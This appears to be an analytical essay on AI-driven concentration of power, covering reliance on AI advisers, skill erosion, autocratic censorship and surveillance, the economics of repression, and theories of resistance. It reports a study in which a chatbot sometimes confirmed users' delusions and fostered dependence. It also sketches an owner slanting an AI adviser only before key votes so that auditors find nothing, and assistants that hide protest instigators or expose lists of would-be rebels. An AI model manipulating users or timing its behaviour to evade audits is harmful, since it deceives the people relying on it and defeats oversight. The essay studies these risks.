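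Jones and colleagues also asked the students to explain the assistant's errors. The researchers had told the assistant to mislead the students, but even those who knew it was usually wrong thought honest mistakes were about as likely as deliberate deception. People may therefore stop trusting a slanted adviser without suspecting that someone slanted it on purpose.

The students had little at stake, and people may be more careful with decisions that matter to them. In a survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that an AI system's false statements had not changed their trust in it, 20% that their trust had fallen slightly, and 31% that it had fallen a lot. Some of the 49% may have had little trust to lose, since only 3% of participants expressed unlimited trust and several said they relied on AI less when the answer had to be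 right. But these answers were self-reported, and in one of the experiments without feedback, students followed the bad assistant as much as the good one even though they rated it as wrong more often.

### What people hand over to a chatbot

The largest study of reliance in ordinary use is *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Another copy of Claude rated each conversation for these risks, from "none" to "severe".

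Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion. Users handed over their moral judgement to a severe degree in about 1 in 2,100 conversations, and their decisions and actions in about 1 in 6,000. Mild cases of each kind were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. About 1 in 2,500 conversations showed severe dependence, with users saying things like "I can't get through my day without you".

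The problem was most common in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for word-for-word messages to send to a partner, sent them, and came back for the next one. Claude generally did not push them into this, as they asked what to do and seldom objected to the answer. Anthropic describes this as people voluntarily giving up their judgement. Oberman's equation leaves out the users' part, because in it only the adviser's messages build reliance.

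The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more approval than average. Approval fell below average when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regret, for example after sending a message that no longer felt like their own. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations highly. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognise, but it can mistake unrecognised harm for success.

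This gives some support to Oberman's assumption that reliance brings approval. But the researchers also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by how much people are likely to prefer them. They had Claude write 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies, then selected the answers the preference model scored highest. Selecting answers this way hardly changed the share that were disempowering. Training on approval may therefore neither discourage dependence nor actively encourage it.

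The study does not show whether anyone's reliance grew, because it did not follow people from one conversation to the next. Among conversations that users rated, problematic ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether users had changed or only the kinds of users who left ratings. The automated ratings were also rough. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

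### Losing the ability to do without

A person who wants to stop relying on an adviser needs the skill to do the task alone. Oberman's model assumes that people remain as capable on their own as before. Suppose instead that the person with the hard task has lost some skill and now manages it only 80% of the time without help. If *ε* is two thirds, their guarantee falls from 0.33 to 0.27. If they stop taking advice altogether, it recovers only to 0.8, because giving up the adviser does not restore the lost skill.

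Several experiments suggest that relying on AI can quickly leave people less able to work without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better with AI help, but once they lost it, they did significantly worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. *Brainrot* (2026) describes a study of 52 novice programmers by Shen and Tamkin. Those with AI help weren't significantly faster, and they understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they had used the AI passively.

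How people use AI help seems to matter more than how often they use it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment with a simulated assistant, people who asked for help did worse after the researchers removed the assistant. But how much they had thought for themselves while it was available predicted their later performance better than how often they had asked for help. The requests may not have caused all of the difference, because people who struggle with puzzles are also more likely to ask for help.

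These studies cover short periods, and mostly show people failing to learn something new. Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is weaker. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the best-known case, in which doctors looked for growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it, down from 28.4% before. But only 19 doctors took part, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. The number of adenomas found per colonoscopy also did not fall significantly, though a real loss of skill should have reduced it too.

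*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a stricter test, which compares the decisions people make after losing an algorithm's help with those they would have made without ever having had it. The colonoscopy study could not make this comparison because it had no similar group of doctors who never used AI. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, concludes that nobody has shown that AI erodes skill formation across a whole population, and that existing measurements could not detect such an effect.

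Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing power. As *Who's in Charge?* points out, people who navigate by GPS can get where they want just as well without knowing how to steer by the stars. The loss matters more if people need the skill to judge the advice they get. An official who can no longer follow an economic argument can't tell whether a model's forecast is slanted, and a second adviser would help only if she had some way of deciding which to trust. Even if she kept the skill, her ministry might be unable to run without AI.

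### One adviser, many voters

Heavily dependent users are probably too few to give anyone much power over a country. But an adviser with many users can decide a close vote even if each relies on it very little.

Suppose 48% of voters support a proposal and 52% oppose it. On both sides, 40% of people use the same AI adviser, which recommends voting for the proposal. One in ten of the opponents who use it follow the recommendation. The share of voters who change sides is

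0.52 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 2.08%

The proposal now wins by about 50.1% to 49.9%, although nearly 98% of voters voted as they would have anyway. Even the adviser's users have each lost little, since with an average reliance of 0.1 they act on their own judgement nine times out of ten. But if the adviser's owner chose the recommendation, the owner decided the result. Oberman's measure would not capture this, because it covers one person and one adviser.

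This power is limited, like that of other small shifts in opinion. It would raise support for a proposal from 40% to 42.4%, and the proposal would still lose. An equally persuasive competitor with half the users would cancel nearly all of the effect.

Without such a competitor, the owner's influence could add up over many close votes, particularly in a legislature or council whose members all used the same system. The owner would only need to slant the advice before those votes, so an auditor who tested the system at any other time would find nothing wrong.

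## Why a secure ruler might not need to oppress

A company that can win close votes through its AI adviser has little reason to arrest the people who vote the other way. Autocrats without such systems have also learned to hold on to power with less open violence. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, estimated how many people dictators had killed or imprisoned for political reasons, covering leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years in a row. Their count of killings includes executions, deaths in custody and the shooting of unarmed protesters, but not deaths in two-sided fighting.

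| Share of leaders with | Earlier leaders | Leaders who took power in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (took power in the 1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in their peak year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
| More than 100 political prisoners in their peak year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations that they tortured dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

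The decline in political killings is probably real, because human rights groups watch dictators more closely than they used to, which should have made recent leaders look worse. Fewer civil wars don't explain it, since killings fell even more steeply among leaders who faced no civil war or major insurgency. But many recent autocrats are still brutal. Syria's Bashar al-Assad, for example, averaged nearly 1,500 political killings a year up to 2015, when the data end.

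### Looking competent

Guriev and Treisman call the less violent rulers informational autocrats. Their examples include Alberto Fujimori in Peru, Viktor Orbán in Hungary and, in his later years, Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. These rulers hold elections, talk about economic growth and public services, and try to convince people that they govern well.

In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and people live better on average under a competent one. Most of the public can't observe his competence directly, so they judge it by their own living standards, his propaganda and what a small informed elite tells them. Because the elite knows whether he is competent, an incompetent ruler has to bribe or censor its members. If the public still finds out, it overthrows him. In the full version of the model (Guriev and Treisman 2020, *A theory of informational autocracy*),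 he can also equip the police to put down an uprising. But whatever he spends on bribes and censors can't go toward raising living standards, which the public can see.

Violence is a poor choice for this kind of ruler because it makes him look less capable. Guriev and Treisman describe how Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, dealt with a television magnate. An aide suggested death threats, but Montesinos had the magnate stripped of his Peruvian citizenship instead, which barred him from owning media under the rules against foreign ownership. Lee criticised Malaysia's prime minister for arresting a rival under a security law instead of charging him with an ordinary crime.

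If the model is right, educated people should think less of such rulers than everyone else does. Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017 fit this prediction. In authoritarian states, people with a university education approved of their leaders less than others did, while in established democracies they approved more. Where the press was least free, graduates were also up to almost eight percentage points less likely than others to believe that it had a lot of freedom. This supports the model only modestly, because graduates may also dislike autocrats for reasons unrelated to competence, such as more liberal values.

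All of these rulers were visible. Everyone in Singapore knew that Lee was in charge, and he hid only some of his methods. But the model suggests that independent AI advisers could make an incompetent ruler much harder to protect, by telling the whole public what only the elite knows now. Advisers that the ruler controlled would let him reach everybody, including much of the elite.

### Censorship that people hardly notice

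Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told the USCC, which advises the US Congress on China, that the Chinese government controls information through fear, friction and flooding. Fear means threatening to punish people. Friction makes information harder to get, for example by blocking a foreign website so that readers need special software to open it. Flooding buries the information under distractions.

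Friction and flooding help a government avoid attention. Most Chinese internet users don't know about the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, according to *Censorship in China*, the South China Morning Post's review of Roberts's book. Fear can backfire by drawing attention to the subject. Roberts found that users were more likely to keep posting about a topic after the authorities censored them.

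In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) tested what happens when censorship becomes easy to bypass. They recruited 1,800 university students in Beijing and gave some of them, chosen at random, 18 months of free access to software for getting past the Great Firewall. Nearly half never used it, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the published study, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, puts the share who used it to read foreign news at less than 5% when they had no further incentive.

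Chen and Yang encouraged other students to read foreign news for four months, first with newsletters about foreign websites and then with small payments for answering quizzes about the news. These students' time on the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* rose from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week, nearly half as much as the newspaper's American subscribers spend on its main site. They kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students later paid for access themselves.

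Their opinions changed too. Stanford SCCEI reports that by the end they trusted the Chinese government 21% less than students without access did, rated its economic performance 1.25 points lower on a ten-point scale, and were 64% more likely to plan graduate study abroad. Across all the outcomes Chen and Yang measured, the typical student moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th, a noticeable but modest change.

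Fear probably doesn't explain why the students had shown little interest earlier, since a small quiz prize would not protect anyone from the police. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated what uncensored news was worth to them. Lukes asked for evidence that people would have thought differently without the exercise of power, and the experiment provides it. These students supported their government partly because they didn't know certain things, and nobody had to threaten them to keep them uninformed.

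News spread only a little from one student to another. If a student read foreign news and knew about a censored event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Using these results, Chen and Yang simulated what would happen if many more students got the software. Most of them would remain uninformed with the software alone, but the news would reach the entire student population if they also got the encouragement. This kind of censorship can therefore survive when many people have a way around it, but might not if many of them also want to read uncensored news.

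The Chinese government once created such a wish by accident, when it suddenly blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014 during protests in Hong Kong. Chen and Yang cite research by William Hobbs and Roberts on what followed. About half of the Chinese users in their sample stayed on Instagram, which required software that got past the Great Firewall. One such program rose overnight from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in China. The number of new Twitter accounts in mainland China jumped by more than 600% that day, although Twitter had been blocked there since 2009. Many readers also turned to blocked Wikipedia pages about Chinese politics.

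Most of the newcomers to Twitter followed entertainers and athletes, and they had wanted the software only to keep looking at photos, not to protest against censorship. Once they had it, they could read everything else too. *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and Roberts, 2022) found that emergencies can have a similar effect. A ruler who governs by friction therefore has to avoid disrupting people's habits, which is hardest in a crisis, when he most wants to control what they read.

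### Facial recognition and protest

China's police have AI to deal with people who protest anyway. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined records of local unrest with records of police purchases. After unrest in an area, its police bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras in the next quarter.

Simply comparing areas with more and less AI would not show whether it works, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather. Thunder and heavy rain, for example, affect how likely people are to protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. In an area with an average amount of police AI, weather that was one standard deviation more favourable to unrest increased it by about 0.92 standard deviations. In an area with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was only

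0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69

which is a quarter less. Where the police had bought both AI and cameras, the effect of the weather fell by about half. AI that other government departments had bought made no detectable difference, which suggests that the result is not just due to better-run local governments. The estimate for AI without cameras is fairly imprecise, however, and Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

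Facial recognition doesn't remove people's reasons for protesting. If it reduces protest, it probably does so by helping the police find protesters or by making people expect to be found. A visitor to a city where this happened would see fewer protests and might conclude that the residents were happier. The police hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks. A ruler who needs fewer officers on the street also has fewer people who might refuse an order.

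### When quiet rule turns violent

Guriev and Treisman used Vladimir Putin's Russia as an example of an informational autocracy, partly because their data showed no more than 100 political prisoners and fewer than five political killings a year under him. Russia has since changed. In August 2020 somebody poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent. The authorities jailed him when he returned to Russia the following January, and a court then banned his organisations as extremist. In October 2021 Memorial, Russia's best-known human rights group, listed 420 political prisoners. Two months later the Supreme Court ordered Memorial to close.

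After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the police detained thousands of anti-war protesters. A new law made spreading "false information" about the army punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Navalny died in an Arctic prison in 2024.

This is strong evidence that informational autocracy need not last, and it fits the model fairly well. Guriev and Treisman warned that such rulers are vulnerable to downturns, because people know when they have lost their jobs, whatever the news reports. Russian living standards had stagnated for years. Navalny was also reaching the public directly, and his film about a palace he said belonged to Putin got more than 100 million views on YouTube within weeks. When manipulation was no longer enough, Putin could still use the police.

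Other countries have taken different paths. Turkey's government detained tens of thousands of people after a coup attempt in 2016. Taiwan went from open dictatorship to informational autocracy and then to democracy in the 1990s. Guriev and Treisman think that continued development eventually leads to democracy, because it creates more educated people than a ruler can afford to bribe or censor. They assume that growth depends on educated people. If AI systems did most of the skilled work, an autocrat could have growth without educating the population.

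But the rulers in all of these cases knew they could lose power. The cases show that a calm autocracy can turn violent when its ruler feels threatened, but they leave open what a ruler would do if nothing could threaten him.

### When repression stops paying

80,000 Hours describes an argument that a secure ruler would be gentler. Autocrats repress people partly to protect their position. If that position were completely safe forever, they would gain nothing by restricting speech or torturing dissidents, though some might still do it out of spite or fanaticism. 80,000 Hours thinks the argument is plausible enough to consider, but doesn't find it an especially convincing reason for comfort.

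A simple version of the argument is that repression pays only if

*q* × *L* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that a revolt would otherwise succeed, *L* is what the ruler would lose if it did, and *C* is the cost of repression. This assumes that repression removes the whole threat. If it removes only a share *r*, the left side becomes *r* × *q* × *L*.

A ruler who oppresses people has to pay police, and frightened people may work less or emigrate. Violence can also make a revolt more likely. Guriev and Treisman cite a study of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government responded to an unarmed protest by killing more than 25 people. In 30% of these cases the crackdown brought more people out against the government, and in 17% members of the security forces defected. A hidden ruler would also risk discovery, because a wave of arrests would make people ask who had ordered it.

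As *q* falls to zero, so does the left side of the inequality, and the motive to repress disappears. It can disappear well before *q* reaches zero. Suppose the ruler would lose 1,000 units of whatever he values in a successful revolt, and repression uses up 20 units but halves the chance of one. If that chance is below 4% without repression, repressing leaves him worse off.

However, the technology that makes a ruler safer could also make repression cheaper. Automated surveillance needs few officers, and automated soldiers don't defect. If people no longer do most of the work, frightening them does little harm to the economy. If the cost of repression fell from 20 to 1, it would remain worthwhile until the chance of a successful revolt fell to 0.2%. A ruler who expected to stay in power for centuries would also have much more to lose, which would lower that threshold further. So the argument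 works for a perfectly safe ruler, but one who is almost safe might still find repression worthwhile.

He would also have to know how safe he was. People under a dictator have good reason to hide their opinions from him, so he may fear a revolt that nobody is planning. AI systems monitoring everyone might reassure him, but only if he trusted the systems and the people who maintained them.

### Why the same ruler might stop sharing

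Fear of revolt also gives rulers a reason to treat people well. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) to try to explain why elites have ever given up power without losing a war or a revolution. The poor are usually too disorganised to threaten the rich, but occasionally they can, for example during a slump. The rich could then promise to share their wealth, but the poor know that the rich would have little reason to keep the promise once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it is harder to take back.

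Acemoglu and Robinson's leading example is Britain, where Parliament extended the vote in 1832 after riots and with a recent revolution in France in mind. The prime minister, Earl Grey, said openly that he wanted reform to prevent a revolution. The 1832 act mostly helped the middle class, and historians have proposed other reasons for such reforms, including competition between parties for new voters, but few doubt that fear played a part.

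Sharing wealth therefore pays under the same kind of condition as repression. Suppose it costs the ruler 30 and removes three quarters of the threat, while repression still costs 20 and removes half. With the same loss of 1,000 as before, his net gains are:

| Chance of a successful revolt | Net gain from repression | Net gain from sharing wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 − 20 = 30 | 75 − 30 = 45 |
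| 3% | 15 − 20 = −5 | 22.5 − 30 = −7.5 |
| 0% | −20 | −30 |

At 10% this ruler does best by sharing. At 3% he has no selfish reason to share or repress. But if automation cuts the cost of repression to 1, repression becomes worthwhile at 3%, with a net gain of 14, while sharing still isn't. A ruler could therefore pass through a period, on the way to complete safety, when he has a selfish reason to repress people but none to share with them. The numbers are invented, but the same sequence follows whenever the cost of repression falls faster than the cost of sharing.

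Automation could also take away the leverage people have as workers and soldiers. Their right to vote would not protect them much if the ruler could safely ignore or abolish elections.

The subjects' treatment would depend on the ruler's own wishes. He might be generous out of affection, religious duty or a desire for admiration, and his subjects would then be in the position of the kindly master's slave. If several people shared power, a losing faction might offer the public something in return for support, but that would mean none of the rulers was secure yet.

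### Abundance and oil

A ruler who cared only slightly about other people might still let them live well, because in a rich enough economy he would hardly notice the cost. Paying 8 billion people $50,000 each a year would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world economy now produces. If AI made the economy a hundred times larger, the same payments would take less than 4% of it. 80,000 Hours accepts that most people in such a world could live better than the richest do today, as long as the powerful allowed it.

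Cheap goods would not settle every conflict, though. If the ruler wanted a stretch of coast where a million people lived, extra wealth would not create another one for him. He could pay them to move, but he would not have to. 80,000 Hours warns that a secure ruler would be strongly tempted to abandon people's interests whenever they became inconvenient, and would face no consequences for doing so.

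Oil states are a partial comparison, because their governments can pay citizens without taxing them. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,500) and free basic food for over a year, officially to mark two national anniversaries. Saudi Arabia announced a programme of about $130 billion for housing, wages and benefits, which also created 60,000 jobs in the ministry that runs the police. The Saudi government also banned demonstrations and sent troops to neighbouring Bahrain, where the monarchy was crushing an uprising.

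This looks more like Acemoglu and Robinson's theory than generosity from secure rulers. The rulers gave out money when they were nervous, and they strengthened the police at the same time. Kuwait's gift also went only to citizens, not to the foreign workers who made up most of the country's workforce. Kuwait needed their work but could deport them, so they had little power to demand a share.

Governments with oil wealth don't have to share it. Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. After companies found large oil reserves there in the 1990s, average income rose to among the highest in Africa, while much of the population stayed poor. Norway shares its oil wealth widely, but its voters can remove a government that doesn't. Neither case closely matches a ruler with a fully automated economy, since even Obiang needs soldiers who will obey him. Still, the contrast suggests that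 wealth lets a government treat people well but doesn't give it a reason to.

### Force in reserve

A calm country may still depend on latent coercion, which is force that would be used if needed but that nobody sees because nobody provokes it. Guriev and Treisman note that a new dictator may have to prove he is willing to use violence, and that his reputation can then last for years without further killings. To count this early brutality, they averaged killings over each leader's whole time in power.

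Their method doesn't count brutality that a leader inherited. Estimated state killings in Cuba fell from fewer than 100 a year under Fidel Castro to single digits under his brother Raúl. But Raúl inherited Fidel's police force, and Cubans already knew what it could do. He usually held dissidents for only a few days, which was enough to intimidate them without attracting much notice. In Morocco, King Hassan's government killed about 16 people a year for political reasons, while human rights groups and other sources report fewer than one a year under his son. Both successors may have governed more gently, but fear created by their predecessors probably also helped keep people quiet.

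An investigator could distinguish this kind of calm from contentment by looking at what the ruler spends money on. Chinese police forces bought facial-recognition systems after unrest, which suggests that officials did not expect goodwill to keep the peace. A large security budget is only weak evidence, because governments also worry about crime and foreign enemies. The treatment of the first few people who openly refused to obey would be more informative. Force probably mattered little if the authorities ignored them or gave way, but it mattered a great deal if they disappeared for a weekend and stopped objecting when they returned.

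Latent coercion also makes it harder to say that nobody feels oppressed, because some people may be quiet out of fear. Others never think about the force, and AI could make this more common by letting a government keep automated weapons in warehouses instead of soldiers on street corners.

The argument that a secure ruler would not repress anyone depends on such force. Even a ruler whom everybody likes can't be certain of staying in power, because people may change their minds. To bring *q* to zero, he needs force that would defeat them if they did. He would have no reason to use it while they stayed content, but giving it up would make him insecure again.

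## Whether people would notice and resist

A ruler who keeps force in reserve expects that his subjects may turn against him. James Scott, a political scientist who studied peasants in South-East Asia, thought most subject peoples have already done so in private. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), he drew on slavery, serfdom, caste and similar systems to argue that quiet among the powerless is mostly an act. If he is right, struggle is seldom absent, and observers who report that a population has no complaints have probably seen only how people behave in front of the powerful.

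### What people say in private

Scott used "public transcript" for the open dealings between rulers and the ruled, and "hidden transcript" for what the ruled say among themselves. *Analyzing peasant consciousness* (2009), a review of the book, quotes his example of slaves who choke back their anger in front of the master and let it out in their quarters. He expected people to act most carefully where they had most to fear, writing that "the more menacing the power, the thicker the mask" (quoted in *Thought Provokers*). Historians mostly have only the public transcript, so they tend to find consent.

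False consciousness has a thick version, in which people believe in the values that justify their low position, and a thin one, in which they merely think that position is inevitable. Scott accepted that Gaventa's evidence supported both, but he rejected both for the societies he studied. The mockery and anger in the hidden transcript count against the thick version. He pointed out, against the thin version, that people who had never seen an equal society still imagined one. The English rebels of 1381, for example, asked who had been the gentleman "when Adam delved and Eve span". In a passage that Lukes quotes, Scott added that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so if they misjudged their chances, they were too hopeful rather than too resigned.

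He also argued that people who believe the official story can still resist. Any ruling ideology has to promise something to those at the bottom, who can demand that their rulers keep the promise. A paper from C4SS, an anarchist think tank, retells his example of Russian peasants who believed that the tsar was good and that wicked officials were hiding his orders, and who used this belief to justify withholding rents and labour dues. As late as 1902, Ukrainian rebels told a magistrate that the tsar had authorised them to take grain from the gentry. In the Apex scenario, citizens might likewise believe that the council protects their prosperity, and turn against it for that reason if their incomes fell.

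Lukes accepts that many powerless people pretend, but argues that others may genuinely consent or be resigned. When nobody recorded what people said in private, Scott assumes that their deference was tactical, which is what he needs to prove. The same person can also do both, flattering a landlord for show while half believing that landlords are superior. According to a reader's comment on *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, Timothy Mitchell had a related objection to Scott's earlier work. If peasants limit themselves to small acts of defiance because they think exploitation is inevitable, they show the resignation that the thin version describes.

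One of Lukes's examples comes from the economist Amartya Sen. In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, a survey asked widows and widowers about their health. Only 2.5% of the widows said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 48.5% of the widowers, although women were considerably worse off in health and nutrition. Sen thinks the widows had learned to overlook their deprivation. However, answers to an official survey are part of the public transcript, and Scott could reply that the widows had learned not to complain to strangers.

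Scott's own reasoning limits how far his findings apply. He thought that coercion almost immunises people against believing in what they do, because someone who bows to avoid a whipping needs no other reason to bow. If so, people who aren't threatened would have to find their own reasons for going along, and might come to believe them. He also allowed that people may accept their position if they expect to rise out of it, or if they have nowhere left to talk freely, as in some prisons and thought-reform camps.

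Both exceptions could apply to a prosperous society under a hidden ruler. People whose incomes keep rising may feel that they are getting ahead. If they discuss their worries mainly with assistants that the ruler's company runs, they have fewer places to talk without him listening. The subordinates Scott studied also knew who their masters were and what they took. People can't mock a ruler they don't suspect exists, so Scott's evidence is much stronger for serfs than for the citizens of Apex AI's America.

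### Scenarios without opponents

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that some forecasts about AI portray people as far too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines the gradual disempowerment scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that all the feedback in them makes matters worse, with each loss of human influence speeding up the next and hardly anyone pushing back. He grants that both discuss ways of governing AI, but thinks they neglect conflict, which has accompanied many earlier technological changes. He describes several mechanisms that could produce conflict, and some would survive a concentration of power better than others.

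People respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A false rumour that a bank is failing can ruin it, because customers withdraw their money. Jedlička notes that whether AI caused a company's lay-offs may matter less than whether the public blames AI for them. People would still interpret events under concentrated power, but a ruler who controlled most of the advice they got could influence whom they blamed. They might be angry at immigrants or a foreign government rather than at him.

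Beliefs have more effect when people organise around them. Jedlička gives the examples of the Luddites, who broke textile machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He adds that the workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. But such movements can fail. The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Displaced professionals also could not threaten to strike, because they would no longer have jobs. Jedlička also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it.

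Another mechanism is reactance, psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems under threat. It would lead people to resist a ruler who suddenly banned something popular. They would be less likely to resist an adviser who forbids nothing, because people have to perceive a threat before they react to it.

Differences between countries are the protection most likely to survive, because they don't require the ruler's subjects to act. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, China and the European Union, which have different laws and institutions. If one country fell under a hidden ruler, a free neighbour could shelter exiles, publish what they knew and show people another way to live. This protection would disappear if one actor held power over all the major countries, or if they all depended on the same AI systems.

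Jedlička's critique therefore works best for the period before power has concentrated. He uses "social singularity" to mean the point at which people react to the AI they expect strongly enough to redirect its development. They would still have votes and jobs at that point. But he concedes that a suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or even permanently.

### How discontent stays invisible

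Everyone in a country may want change and do nothing, because each person thinks the others are content. The economist Timur Kuran calls the cause preference falsification, which means publicly claiming to want something other than what one privately wants. Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition seems weak, and that their silence keeps it looking weak. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can persuade a few more people to speak, which encourages others, until support for the government collapses.

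This could explain why revolutions surprise even revolutionaries. In an interview with the magazine Persuasion, Kuran recalled that a few weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin said he would never see the great revolution. East Germans were just as surprised in 1989. When pollsters asked them a few months later whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution, only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise.

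But Kuran's theory can be hard to disprove, because one can suspect hidden discontent anywhere and use it to explain any revolution afterwards. In East Germany, people also had a new reason to protest, because the Soviet Union had stopped keeping allied governments in power.

Researchers can test for hidden discontent by letting people answer indirectly. They ask one randomly chosen group how many of three politicians they support, and ask another group the same question with the country's leader added to the list. The difference between the two averages estimates the share of people who support the leader, and nobody has to say which names they counted. When Timothy Frye and colleagues tried this in Russia in early 2015, they estimated support for Putin at about 80%, compared with nearly 90% when they asked directly. Some people were probably hiding their opposition, but most of his support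 seemed sincere. The method can't show whether people would still have supported him if they had been better informed.

Even when discontent is real, small differences between people can decide whether anyone acts on it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. Suppose a hundred people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, starts rioting alone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. The person with a threshold of 2 then joins them, and eventually all hundred are rioting.

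If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, everyone except the instigator would be waiting for at least two others. Only one person would riot. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, add a group of people who are all eager to act but unwilling to go first:

| Thresholds of the hundred people | Average threshold | How many join |
|---|---|---|
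| 0, 1, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, … 99 | 49.51 | 1 |
| 1 for everyone | 1 | 0 |

The first two crowds have almost the same feelings, and the third is the most eager to act, but an observer would probably call the first crowd angry and the other two content.

Real people don't follow such exact rules. Macy and Evtushenko therefore let chance affect each decision:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

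Here *p* is the probability that a person takes part, *T* is their threshold and *L* is the percentage of the group that took part in the previous round. The larger *m* is, the more closely people stick to their thresholds. With *m* at 0.2, one of the values they use, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of joining when only one person in a hundred is rioting. In the second group, an average of about four people would take part in the next round instead of one, so the riot could spread after all.

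Macy and Evtushenko found that a little randomness made the outcome less dependent on exactly who was in the group, and that this effect grew with the group's size. Randomness could even start an uprising without a natural instigator. They suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring, though they show it only in simulations. If they are right, a ruler of millions can't rely on luck to keep discontented people from acting, and would have to interfere.

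### Blocking a cascade, or starting one

Suppose the hundred people in the first group learn about one another only through a personalised news feed. Hiding the instigator from one person, the one with a threshold of 1, would be enough to stop the riot. The other 98 could see what was happening and would still stay at home, because each is waiting for at least two rioters. An AI system that talked to people every day might be able to guess who was closest to joining.

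Monitoring could have the same effect without hiding anything. If knowing that cameras would identify every rioter raised each person's threshold by one, the group would have no instigator and nobody would riot. A ruler could also use monitoring to find instigators early and offer them good jobs, which would attract less attention than arresting them.

These methods would be much less reliable in a real country, where people also see crowds in the street and hear from friends. Among millions of people there would be many possible instigators, and the system would have to hide each of them from many others. The more it hid, the more likely it would be that two people compared their feeds and discovered what was hidden, which would give them a new grievance.

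AI could also make it easier for people to act together. Each person could privately tell an AI assistant how many others would have to join before he did. The assistants could then work out whether enough people were willing and, if so, tell them all at the same moment, so that nobody would have to go first. In each of the three groups in the table, nobody needs more than 99 others, so all hundred people would act.

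However, somebody would then hold a list of everyone willing to rebel. If the company people wanted to oppose also ran their assistants, it could read the list, or tell each person on it that hardly anyone else was interested. Such a tool would therefore help people only if they set it up while they still had assistants they could trust, and a violent mob could use it just as well.

### Opposition so far

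Opposition to AI is already public, and some of it has worked. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition in the United States, reported in 2025 that 142 groups in 24 states were fighting data centres. It estimated that this opposition had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion. In August 2025 the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a plan to bring a large data centre into the city. The developer then pursued a version outside the city limits that would not need the city's water.

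The Tucson campaigners objected mostly to how much water and electricity the data centre would use. Such campaigns show that people resist harms they can see, but not that they would notice a few companies gaining power. Slanted answers from an AI adviser could be harder to notice because they would not take up land or raise anyone's electricity bill.

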